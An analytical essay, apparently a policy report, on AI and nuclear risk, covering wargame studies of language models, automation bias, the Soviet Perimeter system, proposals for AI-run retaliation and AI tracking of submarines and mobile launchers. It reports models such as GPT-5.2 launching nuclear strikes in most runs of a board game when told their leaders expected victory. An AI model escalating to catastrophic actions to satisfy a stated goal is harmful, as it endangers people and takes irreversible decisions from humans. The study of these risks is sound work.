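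In two other studies, GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons varied greatly with the test. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that their leaders expected them to win a board game, and that a nuclear strike would win it at once with no possible retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched the strike in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and language. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 76 crisis scenarios by international relations experts. Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though threats made up between 8 and 22 per cent.

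Small changes in wording can affect how often a model launches. In one of Touchent's scenarios, where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In another, an instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent, although the rest of the prompt stayed in English. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

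Analysts disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training data, because writers on nuclear strategy have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a war. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals designers set are the cause. In their games, AI players found ways out of a border crisis even after one side received extra nuclear weapons, and used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI-run games in which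 nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

The results from GPT-5.2 support League and Dawson's view that the design of a game matters a lot. But the model matters too. When Jensen and colleagues asked different models identical questions, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

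Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to write down ways of calming the situation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their result does show that users can change a model's tendencies with little effort, but a staff that favours force could just as easily make the advice more aggressive. The study didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well.

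It remains unclear whether people would do better than AI models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a crisis between the United States and China, and had three OpenAI models simulate the same kind of teams. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did; for GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, for example in their use of a new AI weapon, but they were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon.

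The models were poor at simulating disagreement. Their simulated advisers maintained what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", and making the players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. An aide who asks a model to simulate a debate among advisers may therefore get the same opinion from all of them.

Payne's study had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so neither can show that models are readier than people to use nuclear weapons. Human players don't face real stakes in a game either, though they can at least imagine losing their families. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, but not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That objection matters less for AI advice, because anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser needs to know how the model behaves. The larger gap is that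 none of these experiments tested what a leader does after reading a model's advice.

All the models in these studies are also older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026. Newer models may be more cautious or less, so every release would need new tests.

The most useful finding for a leader's staff may be that the models' answers are unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times. On the crisis questions, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and 24 per cent of the time a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A leader who reads a single memo would not know that the same model might have recommended something else if asked again.

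### Trusting machines too much and too little

People who work with automated advice can trust it too much, so that they act on a wrong recommendation or miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. This is called automation bias. They can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative.

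Kahn and colleagues tested future army officers for both mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to either mistake, and their trust better matched how reliable the advice was.

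This is encouraging, but the study can't show that military training was the reason. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did were answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, without fear, exhaustion or a commander waiting for an answer.

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A leader given a short briefing on AI could therefore be more likely to over-rely on it than one given none.

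More accurate software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an aid is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of its answers do harm. If engineers cut the error rate to 2 per cent, but users relax and catch only 10 per cent of the errors, 1.8 per cent of the answers still do harm, which is hardly any safer than before.

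Too little trust in a computer system can be just as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Horowitz expects organisations to trust AI too much at first and too little later. When a technology is new, people think it works better than it does. In this "hype period" they stop looking for errors. As the technology improves, trust may lag behind, creating what Horowitz calls a "trust gap", in which people ignore advice that is better than they think. The goal is calibration, which means trusting a system about as much as it deserves.

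People need feedback to learn how far to trust an AI system, and those using one for advice in a nuclear crisis would get very little. An army that uses AI to find targets can check thousands of results and learn where the software fails, but there is no record of nuclear crises in which leaders followed a model's advice. Exercises could provide some feedback, but their designers would have to decide what the right answer was. If developers replace the model every few months, users may have to start again before they have learned how far to trust the previous one.

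### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Most nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. The best argument that this is enough is that people caught machine errors in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. But those people could check the warnings against other evidence or their own expectations. A leader who only approves or rejects what appears on a screen is much less able to catch an error.

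A leader's scarcest resource is time. Blair estimates that the president would have seven minutes to decide, which is too short for anyone to compare a summary with 400 original reports. Staff would have to make the comparison beforehand, which they could do in a crisis that lasts days but not after a surprise warning.

A leader also needs some information that hasn't passed through the same model as the rest. If three advisers all prepared with the same software, they may repeat the same error, and their agreement would make it seem more convincing. Staff cuts make this more likely, because if 20 people with AI do the work of 2,000, far fewer people are left who might notice that something is wrong.

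The leader must also know which parts of a briefing came from AI. This is hard, given Shanahan's warning about summaries that people wrote for unrelated purposes. An "AI-assisted" label alone would be of little use. It would help more to know what material the model had processed, who chose the options, and whether the model produced the same answer when someone repeated the question.

Finally, people have to be free to disregard the advice. An officer who overrules a model and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why, while one who follows it can blame the software. Petrov went against his instructions, but few officers will want to tell the president to ignore a system that reports an incoming attack with 95 per cent confidence.

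People can also make the decisive choice long before the crisis. Israel's forces used a system called Lavender to search for suspected fighters in Gaza, and early reports said operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that commanders had decided in advance what confidence level to accept. In a nuclear system, whoever sets such a threshold in peacetime may influence the outcome more than the person who gives the final approval.

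Supporters of AI advice reply that leaders without it depend on rushed briefings from tired people with biases of their own. Good software could translate intercepted messages, show when a rival's launchers last left their base, or find a report that contradicts the prevailing view. Panda and Reddie, who are sceptical of games in which models play each other, suggest that models could help human players think through how an adversary might respond. In a crisis that lasts for days, these uses could give leaders clearer facts and more time to consult and negotiate.

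This reply is convincing when the AI supplies facts that somebody can check. For example, an analyst can open the satellite image a model has found and see whether the launchers are there. The reply is much weaker when the AI estimates intent or recommends action, because nobody can check those answers in time. In the experiments, such answers also often changed when researchers asked again.

Faster analysis also does not guarantee more time to think. In the Iran war, faster targeting helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Nuclear commanders could use the hours they save to wait for better information or to act sooner. Horowitz expects the choice to depend mainly on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability. A government that is sure its weapons would survive an attack has little reason to take risks with AI to gain speed, while one that fears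 losing them may feel that it cannot wait for a person to decide.

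## Automated retaliation

A government that fears it cannot wait for a person to decide might arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. To retaliate, a country needs weapons that survive the first strike and someone alive who can order their use. A decapitation strike, which attacks the leaders and their communications, can therefore limit retaliation even if most of the weapons survive. If 90 per cent of a country's submarines survived a first strike, but an order had only a 30 per cent chance of reaching each of them, about 27 per cent of the original fleet would fire back on average.

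Automatic retaliation removes what an attacker would gain by killing the leaders. In Schelling's model, it lowers *h*, the value of a successful surprise attack, so an opponent will tolerate more suspicion before striking first. But the system deters only opponents who know about it, and it increases the risk they face because it might fire by mistake.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union developed such a system, called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand, in the 1980s. Most accounts describe roughly these steps:

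1. In a crisis, leaders who feared losing control of their forces switched the system on.
2. Sensors measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still reach the leadership.
4. If nobody answered, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Rockets took off and broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

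Because Perimeter reacted to explosions, a false satellite warning like the one in 1983 could not on its own have triggered it. A nuclear accident near Moscow might have met two of its conditions at once by setting off the sensors and cutting the link to the leaders. In a conventional war, bombs or a cyberattack might already have cut that link, leaving one fewer safeguard.

Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter's launch process people controlled. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers underground, but also rockets that would send launch codes straight to the missiles, so that silos would open even if their crews were dead. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* calls the system "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Both descriptions could be accurate if the officers made one decision and machines did the rest. Horowitz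 points out that the American system for sending launch orders also needed a person to start it but then delivered them automatically. Public accounts don't establish how free Perimeter's officers would have been to refuse.

Horowitz notes disagreement about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's land-based missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it works and has been improved. His statement is evidence, but a Russian general has a reason to say this even if it isn't true.

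### The proposal for an American system

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider its own automated system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, saw "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system, Perimeter. The American system would go further than Perimeter, which waited for explosions and for silence from the leaders, because it would determine on its own that an attack was incoming.

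Lowther and McGiffin start from the claim that warning times are shrinking. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles, which could be hidden in shipping containers, might not show up on radar at all.

O'Brien (2019) replies in *Whither Skynet?* that the danger has not changed much. Russia's new hypersonic gliders are slower over long distances than ordinary ballistic missiles, so they give leaders more time, although it is harder to tell where they will land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast have threatened Washington for decades. An automated system would also depend on sensors, so it could not react to a stealthy missile that they missed. Lowther and McGiffin themselves expect AI to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree".

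They also argue that leaders and command posts are vulnerable because an enemy could use cruise missiles to destroy key parts of the command system before the main attack. O'Brien would protect the leaders instead of replacing them, which avoids the risk of a software error starting a war. The government could disperse them, add mobile command posts, and restore mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft so that it could stay airborne longer.

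Finally, they argue that deterrence requires an enemy to be certain of retaliation. They consider building forces that could better survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but object that the United States would have to accept many American deaths before responding. Automatic retaliation wouldn't save those people either, because it cannot stop warheads already in flight. At best it might destroy weapons the enemy had held back.

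Retaliation can also be certain without being fast. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, and O'Brien suggests giving their captains a letter of last resort. British prime ministers write such letters, which tell a captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. Perimeter is meant for the same situation, but a person reads the letter, after there has been time to find out whether the attack was real.

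The proposal depends on the system recognising an attack correctly. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered the board game Go, though they admit that nobody can learn nuclear war through repeated play. O'Brien adds that Go players can see every piece. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and in a war it would destroy some of them. If designers made the system ignore lost data, it might also ignore a real decapitation strike, which would cause the same loss of data.

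Data can mislead an automated system even without enemy interference. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it mostly information that fitted their existing fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue in *War on the Rocks* (2024) that automated systems often lack the sense of context that people use to recognise a false alarm.

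A hacker could fake an attack to make an automated retaliation system launch, or secretly disable the system so that it never fired. Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about undetected intrusions like the second.

As a rough illustration, suppose the yearly chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 and automatic retaliation would halve that chance. The system would then make nuclear war less likely only if its chance of firing by mistake were below one in 2,000 a year. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. Simulations could not fully replace that experience.

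O'Brien does want AI to help analysts sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Software that connected them sooner could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that nuclear warheads might already be there. It would not have needed any power to launch weapons.

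### Automation as a way to make threats believable

An aggressor might also automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more credible. A threat to use them in support of an invasion is hard to believe if the victim's allies can retaliate, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Strategists compare such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in plain view of the other. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work in the same way, because the computer would carry out the threat even if its owner had strong reasons not to.

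*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people control the launch, while in the other, Russian AI launches automatically when warning systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft.

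In the first two experiments, 800 and about 1,060 members of the public each read one of these two versions. In the third, 117 members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The researchers stated outright in the first experiment whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, but removed this from the later two because it might have exaggerated the contrast. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

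| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| Public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

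In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people who read the automated version of the threat strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the non-automated version. But 42 to 47 per cent still supported military action under either threat.

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though they put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment didn't test either explanation. In a sample of 117, a nine-point difference is about ten people.

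Automation also mattered less to the MPs than whether the threat was explicit. They first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit threat under human control then increased their opposition to military action by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automation added only another 0.18, so a leader could get most of the effect without building a system for automated retaliation.

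In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz restated their argument for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They call the effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear launch. They expect the temptation to be greatest for a state that fears decapitation, rapid conventional defeat, or losing a war already under way.

Schwartz and Horowitz also discuss how a state could prove that its automated system exists. It would be unlikely to show an enemy the source code, which might reveal a weakness. And if automated threats work, a state can gain by claiming to have a system it never built. They argue, however, that a threat may work even if the target only thinks it might be real.

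Their experiments can't show how much doubt would weaken the threat, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to judge whether the threat was real from public claims and incomplete intelligence. It could also consult allies or make its own threats, which survey participants couldn't do. The results come from one country and one imagined war, so a government with less at stake, or without nuclear weapons, might react differently.

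Automating such a threat could be more dangerous than Perimeter. That Soviet system was designed to detect nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The Russian system in the experiments would launch when it detected conventional missiles or strike aircraft, and an ordinary training flight might look much like an attack.

### Which states might take the risk

If Horowitz is right that states take more risks with AI when they doubt their second-strike capability, some nuclear powers should be much more tempted to automate than others. The United States seems to fit this pattern. Horowitz suggests that senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks partly because the country is confident in its forces. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, partly because it would carry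 nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation because they see themselves as highly vulnerable, but he gives no example of either automating a launch decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that China's arsenal could grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. Horowitz's reasoning implies that this growth should make automated retaliation less attractive to China's leaders, provided that more of the weapons could survive an attack.

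Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is harder to explain because it already has submarines and mobile missiles. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That may be right, but it is a different fear from losing the ability to retaliate. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command while the United States does not.

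The type of government may also matter. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and automation would leave fewer people who could disobey a launch order. But autocrats also like to keep control, which is a reason not to automate. Horowitz adds that militaries in general want weapons that work and that they can control, so even a frightened state might decide against automation.

The theory would look weaker if a state with secure submarines automated its launch decisions, or if several vulnerable states had the technology for years and chose not to use it. If an insecure democracy automated its launch decisions, that would suggest that fear matters more than the type of government, whereas a secure autocracy doing so would suggest that the type of government matters more.

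To test the theory that states automate retaliation when they doubt their ability to retaliate, researchers would have to judge a state's confidence before they knew whether it had automated. When the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, its thousands of warheads and many missile submarines were hard to destroy, but its leaders feared that an attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. Researchers could reasonably count this fear as doubt about retaliation, but if they can always find some fear to explain automation afterwards, no case could prove the theory wrong. They may also struggle to find out which states have automated, because a vulnerable government can benefit from a rumour that its retaliation is automatic.

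## AI surveillance and the survival of nuclear forces

How much a government fears losing its ability to retaliate depends largely on whether its weapons would survive a first strike. A state can protect its weapons by hardening them (in concrete silos, for example), moving and hiding them, or having so many that an attacker can't destroy them all. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, a much-debated 2017 article, Lieber and Press argue that technology is making first strikes easier.

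More accurate missiles have already removed much of the protection that silos gave. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about 90 per cent by 2017. If the United States had fired two such warheads at each of 200 silos in 1985, about 166 silos would have survived on average. At the 2017 rate, the same attack would leave about two.

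AI had little to do with that change. It would mainly affect concealment, which protects missile submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, while Russia and China have both submarines and trucks.

### Mobile missiles

Crews hide mobile missile launchers under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and drive them in short bursts at night or under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani said in a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the United States now probably collects more data on such launchers than its analysts can review.

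Engineers could train a classifier on pictures of launchers, many taken at public parades in Beijing, and use it to mark likely launchers in new satellite images. Other software could compare those marks with radar data and intercepted radio signals, and work out which roads and tunnels a launcher could have reached since it was last seen. Horowitz adds that drones could watch a launcher for much longer than a passing satellite can.

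The attacker then has to hit the launcher before it moves away. If the truck carrying it can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, the area where it could be grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, and the attacker must cover that whole area with warheads. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), one fired on a low path from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away could arrive in ten minutes.

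| Time from sighting to launch | Area to cover, 30-minute flight | Area to cover, 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 7,900 km² | 2,800 km² |
| 2 minutes | 3,200 km² | 450 km² |

Faster analysis alone shrinks the area where a truck could be hiding by about 60 per cent if the missile comes from far away. It helps much more if the missile is already close. The defender can easily respond by driving faster, because a truck that doubles its speed has four times the area to hide in. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker.

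In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated how well radar satellites could track mobile launchers. The attacker would need at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and the defender could defeat them with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. MacDonald thought such satellites unlikely to upset strategic stability. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, was more guarded about China's DF-31, concluding that neither side could be fully confident. Simple countermeasures could stop a planned American radar system from tracking the launchers persistently, but the American arsenal was so large that their survival was still not guaranteed.

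Both studies are about radar in space. An attacker who also used drones, sensors hidden on the ground and intercepted signals might do better, and Lieber and Press emphasise this combination. The launchers would be harder to find in a crisis, since Russia and China can disperse them when they raise their alert level.

### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so searchers rely mainly on sonar, which uses sound. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the searcher, but modern submarines make very little noise and shipping is making the oceans louder. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the range of passive detection seems to be shrinking despite better sonar and signal processing. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. Active sonar sends out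 a pulse and listens for the echo, but hull coatings absorb some of the sound.

AI could help detect submarines by picking faint patterns out of noise and by combining sonar with other data, such as the small disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The US Office of Naval Research has tried to train software to track submarines better than people do. But such software would have to search a vast area, and it faces the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms as a missile warning system.

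Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 30 million square kilometres of ocean, and a search system divides the ocean into squares ten kilometres across. If the system wrongly reports a submarine in one empty square in 1,000, each sweep produces about 300 false contacts and at most ten real ones. An algorithm that made a tenth as many errors would still produce about 30 false contacts, and the searcher would have to send a ship, aircraft or drone to check each one.

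In a sea of one million square kilometres, the original system would produce only about ten. Russian and Chinese submarines are in this weaker position because they mostly stay in waters near home, known as bastions. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres and patrol alone. Russia and China make up for the smaller area by defending it with aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send into the bastions. It had 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

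Stefanick expects that for at least 20 years new technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors near its own coast far more easily than across a distant ocean. A defender can also jam the searcher's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could soon overcome the searcher's disadvantage, since they have little power and can't easily send messages through water. Even covering the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take so many sensors that AI alone could not make it practical.

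Other researchers are less confident. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) reports that Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues looked ahead to the 2050s in *Transparent Oceans?* and found that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to "evaporate". Asia Times reports that the engineering professor David Stupples thinks this could happen in the mid-2030s. The same article mentions Chinese papers describing a system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two RUSI analysts reply that the system would need several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds.

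In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined each proposed technology for detecting submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and it did so gradually. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This is stronger evidence than a general forecast because it tests particular methods, though it can't rule out a method nobody has thought of.

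At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center. Soviet submarines were noisy then and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. The United States found them without modern AI because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

### How many launchers survive

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same chance, *q*, of finding and destroying each one. If the losses are independent, the chance that no launcher survives is *q*¹⁰⁰. At *q* = 0.9, this chance is about 0.003 per cent, and ten launchers survive on average. Even at *q* = 0.99, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent.

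Now add a chance, *c*, of a shared failure that silences every launcher at once, such as the loss of all the links that carry launch orders. The chance of no retaliation becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | No retaliation, if *c* = 0 | No retaliation, if *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 5% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 40% |
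| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |

At *q* = 0.9, a 5 per cent chance of a shared command failure matters far more than better tracking. The attacker would have to raise *q* to about 0.97 to get the same result from tracking alone, and tracking begins to matter more only above that level. A government that worries about AI surveillance might therefore gain more from another independent way to send orders than from another ten launchers. Even with a 5 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, the attacker would still have a 95 per cent chance of suffering it.

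Assuming that launchers are lost independently makes the defender's force look safer than it is. If every crew follows the same timetable, or every truck gives off the same radio signal, software that detects the pattern could expose all the launchers together. That risk would belong in *c* even though no command link had failed. Keeping a mixture of submarines, trucks and silos reduces it, because one discovery is unlikely to expose all of them.

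### The argument over counterforce

Lieber and Press argue that if weapons and sensors keep improving, an arms control agreement that cuts only the number of nuclear weapons may make a first strike more tempting, because it leaves an attacker with fewer targets. The formula supports this point. At *q* = 0.9, the chance that no launcher survives rises from 0.003 per cent with 100 launchers to 12 per cent with 20. They also want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons, which they think could deter a conventional war or stop an opponent from escalating one.

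In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. The objection is narrower than it may seem, because Lieber and Press themselves expect the strongest states to keep survivable forces and weaker ones to struggle to do so.

Analysts also disagree about how successful a first strike would have to be. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be almost pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The rival view, damage limitation, has long been US government policy, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese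 defence institute NIDS, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. Technical progress can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how much damage a leader would accept.

Experts whom the RAND Corporation brought together in 2017 disagreed about whether AI could find nuclear launchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes by trying to fool a second program that learns to spot them. This group argued that most machine-learning methods are inherently open to such manipulation, which states could use to hide their launchers.

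Edward Geist has since argued that AI could improve military deception and so cancel out gains in surveillance. A defender might use software to design decoy trucks, or to time the movements of real and false launchers so that they look alike. If 100 launchers move among 400 convincing decoys and the attacker can destroy only 300 vehicles, each real launcher has at least a 40 per cent chance of survival.

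Deception has limits too. A wooden truck might fool a camera, but a decoy that must also fool radar, heat sensors and radio receivers costs more and is harder to get right. Although the defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker's software looks for, the attacker can't be sure that it has seen through every trick, and this doubt protects the defender even if some decoys are bad. In another RAND workshop, participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications that supply the AI with data instead of fooling it. A country could do this with anti-satellite weapons, though its opponent might take that as the start of a war.

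### Whether advanced AI could end mutual deterrence

Since 2025, much of this debate has focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the system of deterrence that has kept the superpowers from war. If it did, the first country to build AGI might dominate the rest.

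Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in detail that a disarming strike could become practical by the mid-2030s. Such strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, military hardware could cost a tenth as much. The leading country could then afford several huge projects at once: radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could also use much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this would reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one.

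Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. Even if AI eliminated both, between a third and a half of the cost would remain. To bring the total down to a tenth, AI would also have to cut the rest, which includes welding, materials and launch operations, by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of these further savings. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also carry extra costs for documentation and security clearances. A large fall in cost is plausible on these figures, but a tenfold fall would require much cheaper manufacturing as well as savings in research and administration.

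It is more doubtful whether sensors can physically detect submarines. Pimpale expects radar satellites to see the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and lasers to reach submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, but says that satellites could spot a submarine only temporarily. Sanchez considered space-based sensors and found that they didn't improve detection.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably survive. Many countermeasures, such as hanging netting over a road, are simple enough to use without equally good AI. Pimpale would answer that costs fall for the country leading in AI but stay the same for its rival, so the rival eventually loses if both keep building. Much therefore depends on whether hiding a launcher stays cheaper than finding it. Hiding is probably cheaper at present for submarines in the open ocean and, if MacDonald is right about countermeasures,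 for trucks.

The case for a disarming strike is particularly weak on missile defence, which would have to stop any surviving missiles. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. If ten missiles survived and interceptors had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all ten would be only 35 per cent. A country could also deliver a weapon by underwater drone or smuggle one in.

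A leader would have to trust all of these systems to work together the first time, because nobody can rehearse an attack on every launcher and submarine of a nuclear power. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that winning the race to AGI would bring complete domination. They warn that the race itself is dangerous, because a country that expects its rival to gain such power has a reason to attack first.

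These replies are weaker if AI progress is very fast. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives one side an advantage with how fast the other side adapts. If the advantage comes first, the weaker side's forces may be exposed for a time. Armed forces usually take years to test new technology and change their plans, which slows the defender as well as the attacker.

### When a state believes its forces are exposed

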